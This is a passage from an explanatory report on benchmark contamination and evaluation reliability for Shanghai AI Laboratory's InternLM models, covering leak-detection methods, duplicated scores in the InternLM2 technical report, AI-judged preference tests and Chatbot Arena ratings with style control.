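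The comparison with other benchmarks gave a different result. InternLM2-7B scored 62.1 on GSM8K, an estimated 19 points higher than predicted from its score on MathQA, another set of math word problems. InternLM2-Math-7B scored an estimated 39 points higher than predicted. These estimates are imprecise, but their lower confidence bounds, 8 and 27 points, are well above zero.

The researchers did not take this as a sign of leaked questions. A model can write out its reasoning before answering on GSM8K, but in their setup MathQA requires it to choose an option immediately. Small models that have learned to reason step by step therefore do well on GSM8K and badly on MathQA. Phi-2 had an excess of 36 points, and all six StableLM-2 models from the British company Stability AI also had large excesses.

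This explanation is plausible, but practice on GSM8K's training split would have much the same effect, because such practice helps less with problems in another format. The comparison can't separate the two causes, and both probably contributed to InternLM2's excess.

The three 7B models also scored 7 to 11 points too high on HellaSwag compared with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. InternLM2-Math-Base had the largest excess, for which the researchers gave no specific explanation. Several Qwen1.5 models had excesses of 6 to 8 points.

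*ConStat* reports a GSM8K score of 62.1 for InternLM2-7B, almost 9 points below the 70.8 in the InternLM2 report. *ConStat* used different evaluation software and five examples in the prompt instead of four, so the difference probably comes from the test settings rather than contamination.

### The order of multiple-choice options

None of these tests covers the Chinese exams that the 2023 claim depended on. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) came closer, testing 35 models on four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, C-Eval, CMMLU (a Chinese collection similar to C-Eval), and CMB (a set of Chinese medical questions).

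Their method uses the fact that the order of the options usually doesn't matter. Four options can appear in 24 orders. The researchers calculated the probability a model assigns to the full text of a question in each order, and flagged the question as leaked if the original order was the most probable. For a model that has never seen the questions, this should happen by chance for about 1 in 24 questions, or 4%. Because a benchmark's makers or a model's developers may have shuffled the options, a second version of the test looks for any order with an unusually high probability.

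To check the method, the researchers trained Llama2-7B on 500 MMLU questions and tried to tell them from 500 others. The first version was right 71% of the time after the model had seen the questions once, and 91% after it had seen them ten times. With Qwen2-7B and Chinese questions, the first version caught only 26% of the questions the model had seen once. The second version was little better than guessing after one exposure. The method is therefore good at detecting repeated exposure but can't reliably rule out a single exposure.

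It can also raise false alarms. Exam writers often list numbers in ascending order or put "all of the above" last, and a model can prefer such an order without having seen the question. This may be one reason the researchers found little difference between models on MMLU.

Qwen models stood out on all four benchmarks. The first version of the test flagged 42% of the CMB questions for Qwen2-72B. Those questions have five options, which can be ordered in 120 ways, so fewer than 1% would be flagged by chance. Ni and colleagues also said the Yi, DeepSeek and Baichuan families were at slight risk. They tested InternLM too but did not list it among those families, and no InternLM model was among the five most suspicious on MMLU, C-Eval or CMB.

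This is mildly reassuring about the C-Eval scores of the InternLM models that outsiders can download. It can't confirm that the 2023 score was clean, because that score came from the unreleased 104-billion-parameter model. The test also did not include the Gaokao questions, where InternLM's lead over ChatGPT was largest.

### Contamination in other models

Most of the models with strong signs of exposure in these studies are Chinese, but models from other countries show them too. *ConStat* found that France's Mistral-7B scored 8 points higher on GSM8K than its results on new questions predicted, and that Meta's Llama-3-70B scored 7 points too high on ARC. Both gaps are signs of memorised problems, and *ConStat* found no such signs in InternLM2. In the paraphrase test, Microsoft's Orca-2-7B had a wording gap of 34% on GSM8K's training split and 17% on its test split, much like InternLM-20B.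 China's Baichuan2-7B and DeepSeekMath-7B had almost no gap.

Mistral-7B also shows that the methods can disagree. Its wording gap on GSM8K was close to zero on both splits, so the paraphrase test gives no reason to suspect it. Either its developers trained it on material that helped with the test questions without making the wording of those questions more familiar, or one of the two tests is wrong. A clean result from a single method is therefore weak evidence that a model, including InternLM2, is uncontaminated.

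A year later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported the clearest case of leaked test questions in a widely used model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH's test split. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without having seen the whole question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

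This contamination had misled other researchers. Several studies had reported that Qwen2.5 improved at mathematics even when its training rewarded random or wrong answers. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, and the model improved steadily only when correct answers were rewarded. They concluded that the other rewards had mostly helped the model to recall answers it had memorized.

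By November 2026 some models were reciting whole test sets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four Chinese base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model then wrote it out in full with its correct answer. These are the results for two of the benchmarks:

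| Base model | Developer | GSM8K test questions leaked | HumanEval problems leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 80.1% | 96.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 4.4% | 73.8% |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 0.8% | 9.1% |

ERNIE had the highest average score of the four, 85.2, but it fell to 68.6, the lowest, when the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points. This adjustment is harsh because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But leakage on GSM8K ranged from 0.8% to 80.1%, so it can differ greatly between developers in the same country.

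### The later InternLM models

Comparable tests of InternLM2.5, InternLM3 and Intern-S1 are hard to find. Xu and colleagues added Qwen1.5 and Yi1.5 to their online leaderboard in May 2024, two months before the first InternLM2.5 models came out. Studies from 2025 and 2026 focused on Qwen and on the newest models from larger companies.

The results for InternLM2 don't necessarily apply to its successors, which had different training data. Testing those models is technically feasible, because the partial-question test needs only a model that outsiders can download and a benchmark with published questions. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops InternLM, was one of the institutions behind the test.

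## Chatbot Arena and other rankings compared with the official figures

A published score can be unreliable because test questions leaked, or because the people who tested the model made mistakes or chose settings that suit it. Shanghai AI Laboratory produced most of the official figures for InternLM2 and InternLM2.5 with its own software, and its InternLM2 report contains several sets of scores that can't all be right.

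Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote on models' answers, offers an outside comparison for one model, InternLM2.5-20B-Chat. The model did roughly as well there as OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and clearly worse than Google's Gemma 2 27B, which it had beaten on some of the official benchmarks.

### Who runs the tests

The developers used the OpenCompass test software for every evaluation in the *InternLM2 Technical Report* unless they stated otherwise. The same laboratory trained the model, wrote OpenCompass, chose the benchmarks, made some of them and decided which results to publish. InternLM2-Chat-20B came first on CIBench, the team's own set of data-analysis tasks, with 55.4 against 53.8 for Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B-Chat. But it scored lower than Qwen-14B-Chat, by 64.3 to 66.2, on T-Eval, a test of tool use developed by several of the same researchers.

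The best reply to this concern is that the code is open, so anyone can download OpenCompass and the models, inspect the prompts and repeat the tests. Using one program for all models was also an improvement on 2023, when the team copied ChatGPT's scores from other people's papers. The new GPT-3.5 scores on the four exam collections from 2023 are within about three points of the copied ones, so the earlier comparison doesn't seem to have used unusually low figures for ChatGPT.

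But repeating a test requires knowing its settings, and the report is inconsistent about some of them. For TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it gives the number of examples in the prompt as four in the results table but zero in the text. For the translation benchmark FLORES, it gives zero in the table and eight in the text.

Open code can also give some models unfairly low scores. Meta's Llama2-7B-Chat scored 3.0 on the high-school part of RACE, a set of English reading exams, where blind guessing would give about 25. Its base version scored 37.6. The software probably couldn't find an answer in most of the chat model's replies. This problem rarely affects base models, because the developers mostly scored their multiple-choice answers by the probability of each option. InternLM2-Chat-7B scored 85.1, and part of its 82-point lead over Llama2-7B-Chat probably reflects the format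 of the replies.

### Repeated rows in the InternLM2 report

Four sets of scores appear twice in the report, each time for a different model or different benchmarks:

| Repeated scores | One appearance | The other appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 69.1, 53.9, 52.5, 39.9, 51.1 | GPT-3.5 on five exam benchmarks | GPT-3.5 on five language and knowledge benchmarks |
| 68.7, 70.2, 41.9 | Baichuan2-7B-Base on three reasoning benchmarks | GPT-3.5 on the same three |
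| 64.0, 63.0, 60.7, 38.7, 40.7 | InternLM2-7B-Base on five exam benchmarks | InternLM2-20B-Base on the same five |
| 32.3, 38.3, 59.5, 43.8 | Mixtral-8x7B on four programming benchmarks | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, its chat version, on the same four |

The first set almost certainly belongs to the exams, since InternLM's model card for InternLM2-Chat-20B also lists 69.1 for ChatGPT on MMLU. The numbers make little sense as language scores, because GPT-3.5 has 51.1 on FLORES, where no other chat model in the table exceeds 17.3. The misplaced numbers put GPT-3.5 ahead of InternLM2-Chat-20B on three of the five benchmarks, which suggests carelessness rather than an attempt to flatter InternLM's model.

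The second set matters more because the developers drew conclusions from it. They wrote that InternLM2-Chat-20B beat GPT-3.5 by 15.6 points on HellaSwag and by 26.4 points on BBH, a collection of 23 difficult tasks. Both leads are exactly what the repeated numbers give. But the numbers fit Baichuan2-7B-Base, since they are a little below those of the larger Baichuan2-13B-Base on all three benchmarks. If they belong to Baichuan2-7B-Base, the report contains no real GPT-3.5 scores for these tests, and the true leads could be smaller or larger than claimed.

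The third set makes it unclear how much enhancement training, the last phase of pretraining, improved the exam scores. Models as different in size as the 7B and 20B are very unlikely to have identical scores on five benchmarks, and the 20B model did better on all the reasoning and mathematics tests. Enhancement training raised the GAOKAO-Bench score by 17.9 points and the MMLU score by 1.8 if the repeated row belongs to the 7B model, or by 16.4 and 3.7 if it belongs to the 20B model.

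One of the models improved far more on Chinese college-entrance questions than on the American exams in MMLU. The developers also noticed that the gains were larger on AGIEval and GAOKAO-Bench. The enhancement data may have contained a lot of similar exam material, possibly including test questions, which the laboratory's GSM8K test could not detect.

The Mixtral scores are suspicious for the same reason, since further training rarely leaves four programming scores unchanged. The table of base models for programming also includes a chat model, Qwen-7B-Chat. Copying errors probably explain all of this, though the tables alone can't prove it. The report's mathematics tables don't repeat scores in this way.

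### Preference tests with AI judges

Exam scores don't measure whether people like a model's answers. The developers therefore also reported four tests in which another AI model judges the answers:

| Test | Questions | InternLM2-Chat-20B before RLHF | InternLM2-Chat-20B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | 805 | 8.0 | 21.8 | 9.6 |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 80, with follow-ups | 7.3 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
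| CompassArena (win rate, %) | 520, in Chinese | 15.2 | 31.4 | 24.7 |
| AlignBench (score out of 10) | 683, in Chinese | 5.3 | 6.8 | 5.7 |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that a second model rates highly. The second model is trained on preferences between answers. After RLHF, InternLM2-Chat-20B beat GPT-3.5 on three of the four tests but lost on MT-Bench. The developers wrote that InternLM2 achieved "leading scores" on MT-Bench in both sizes. This is wrong for the 20B model, because Mixtral's chat model scored higher in their own table, at 8.3.

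CompassArena, which is easy to confuse with Chatbot Arena, has a fixed set of questions and uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The developers showed GPT-4 Turbo the answers in both orders to reduce any preference based on position, but it may still have other preferences, such as for a particular style. In Chatbot Arena, people ask their own questions and judge the answers.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

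*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, May 2023) presented a site where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two randomly chosen anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site counts only votes cast while the models' names are hidden. Memorized benchmark answers help a model little unless a visitor asks a benchmark question.

The site first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. It later adopted the Bradley–Terry model, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, describe. This method considers all the votes together and finds the ratings that best predict who won. On the site's scale, the expected chance that model A beats model B is:

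P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half of the decisive votes between them, and a model rated 100 points higher should win about 64%. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so a model's rating can rise from one published list to the next without the model improving.

Voters may favor an answer for its length or formatting, apart from its content. The site offers a correction called style control, which adds a term for style to the model:

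ln(P / (1 − P)) = strength of A − strength of B + *c* × (style of A − style of B)

The strengths and *c* are estimated together from the votes. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, *c* accounts for that advantage and the strengths exclude it.

### InternLM2.5 on Chatbot Arena

On 11 February 2026, InternLM2.5-20B-Chat had a rating of 1191, plus or minus 7, from 9,902 votes. It ranked 239th of 304 models, according to Cherry Studio's *Model Rankings* (2026), an automatic copy of the site's data. The closest models were Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, also at 1191, and DBRX Instruct from the American company Databricks, at 1195. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1203, with a margin of error that overlapped InternLM2.5's, and the January 2024 version had 1224.

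The official claims suggested a stronger model. InternLM advertised "state-of-the-art performance on Math reasoning" on the model card, and claimed that the model surpassed Llama 3 and Gemma 2 27B. These are three of the scores that InternLM obtained with OpenCompass:

| Benchmark | InternLM2.5-20B-Chat | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.5 | 75.0 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 79.7 | 63.3 |
| BBH | 76.3 | 71.5 |

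In February 2026, Gemma 2 27B had an Arena rating of 1288, 97 points higher than InternLM2.5's. By the formula above, voters would prefer InternLM2.5's answer in about 36% of decisive votes between the two.

Two earlier lists help explain the gap. Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025) records the ratings of 25 June 2025, before style control. It lacks model names, so the figures below rely on matching developers and vote counts. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), published under the site's later name, gives ratings for 16 October 2025 based only on hard prompts.

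| Model | June 2025, all prompts | October 2025, hard prompts | February 2026, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1237 | 1276 | 1288 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1224 | 1275 | 1276 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 1123 | 1222 | 1224 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1169 | 1214 | 1223 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1161 | 1180 | 1199 |
| InternLM2.5-20B-Chat | 1166 | 1221 | 1191 |

In June 2025, InternLM2.5 was 43 points ahead of the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, equivalent to winning about 56% of the decisive votes between the two. In February 2026, it was 33 points behind, equivalent to winning about 45%. The models hadn't changed, so the likely cause is style control. The same reversal appears within the June list, where InternLM2.5 ranked 125th and GPT-3.5 144th without style control, but 139th and 129th with it.

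Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists an exception for the search rankings in August 2025, so the site seems to have made the style correction its default by then. People preferred InternLM2.5's answers to GPT-3.5's, but apparently more for their style than their content.

InternLM2.5's relative rating also depends on the type of prompt. Across all prompts, it was 8 points below Gemma 2 2B, a model a tenth of its size, but on hard prompts it was 41 points above Gemma 2 2B and level with GPT-3.5. Its hard-prompt rating is based on only 2,605 votes and has a margin of 11 points, but the shift is too large to be mostly chance. A model that is good at reasoning and mediocre at ordinary conversation would show this pattern, so the hard-prompt votes give the official reasoning scores some support. But even on hard prompts, Gemma 2 27B was 55 points ahead of InternLM2.5.

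### Why votes and exam scores can disagree

A gap between exam scores and votes can easily arise without contamination, because preference scores can change a great deal while knowledge stays about the same. During RLHF, InternLM2-Chat-20B's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 8.0% to 21.8% and its CompassArena win rate doubled, while its MMLU score stayed at 66.5 and its C-Eval score fell from 63.7 to 63.0. The same training made the model worse at following precise formatting instructions, lowering its IFEval score from 48.7 to 42.2.

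Language is another likely reason. InternLM2.5's largest official lead over Gemma 2 27B, 16.4 points, was on a collection of Chinese exams. The knowledge those exams test helps on the Arena only when a visitor asks about something related. Many visitors also ask for advice, stories or conversation, which have no single right answer. Chiang and colleagues describe the site's ultimate measure as "human satisfaction", which multiple-choice exams aren't designed to assess.

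The ratings therefore neither confirm nor refute the official benchmark scores, but they show that the claim of "surpassing" Gemma 2 27B was true only for particular skills. Someone who chose a general assistant from the official table would probably have been disappointed.

### Weaknesses of the Arena

Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one the public could download. Willison (2025), in *12 posts tagged “lm-arena”*, quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests for public inspection, added the downloadable version and changed their policies. InternLM2.5's entry has the same name as the model on Hugging Face,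 so there is no obvious sign of a similar substitution.

Anonymous testing before release can inflate a model's rating. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the one with the highest rating, that rating will be too high on average, because the version came first by luck. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model tested this way as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. This reduces the effect of early luck on the final rating, but a developer can still use the votes to learn what the site's visitors like.

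The operators have also found problems with the votes. In September 2025 they began to remove votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, and in January 2026 they applied their filters more consistently, including one for answers that reveal a model's identity. These changes probably explain why InternLM2.5 had about 700 fewer votes in February 2026 than in June 2025. In May 2026 the operators reported that, in contests started from ordinary chats, voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. They corrected for both biases by adding terms to the rating formula, much as they do for style.

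### Other rankings and the later models

Exam-based rankings by outside organizations avoid some of these problems. In *Please add InternLM2.5-20B-Chat and InternLM2.5-7B-Chat to Leaderboard*, a request to the Arena's operators, the Hugging Face user vansin wrote that InternLM2.5-7B-Chat ranked first among models under 12 billion parameters on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face ran that leaderboard's tests itself, so the result didn't depend on OpenCompass or on the laboratory's choice of settings. But training on the published test questions could still inflate a model's rank. The claim also concerns the 7B model, and a first place among small models is compatible with the 20B model's low position on the Arena.

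InternLM2.5-20B-Chat is the laboratory's only model on any of the three Arena lists. The February 2026 list includes neither InternLM3 nor Intern-S1, although both had been out for more than six months. The site's changelog records no additions from either series between August 2025 and October 2026. Arena votes therefore cannot be used to check the official scores of these later models.
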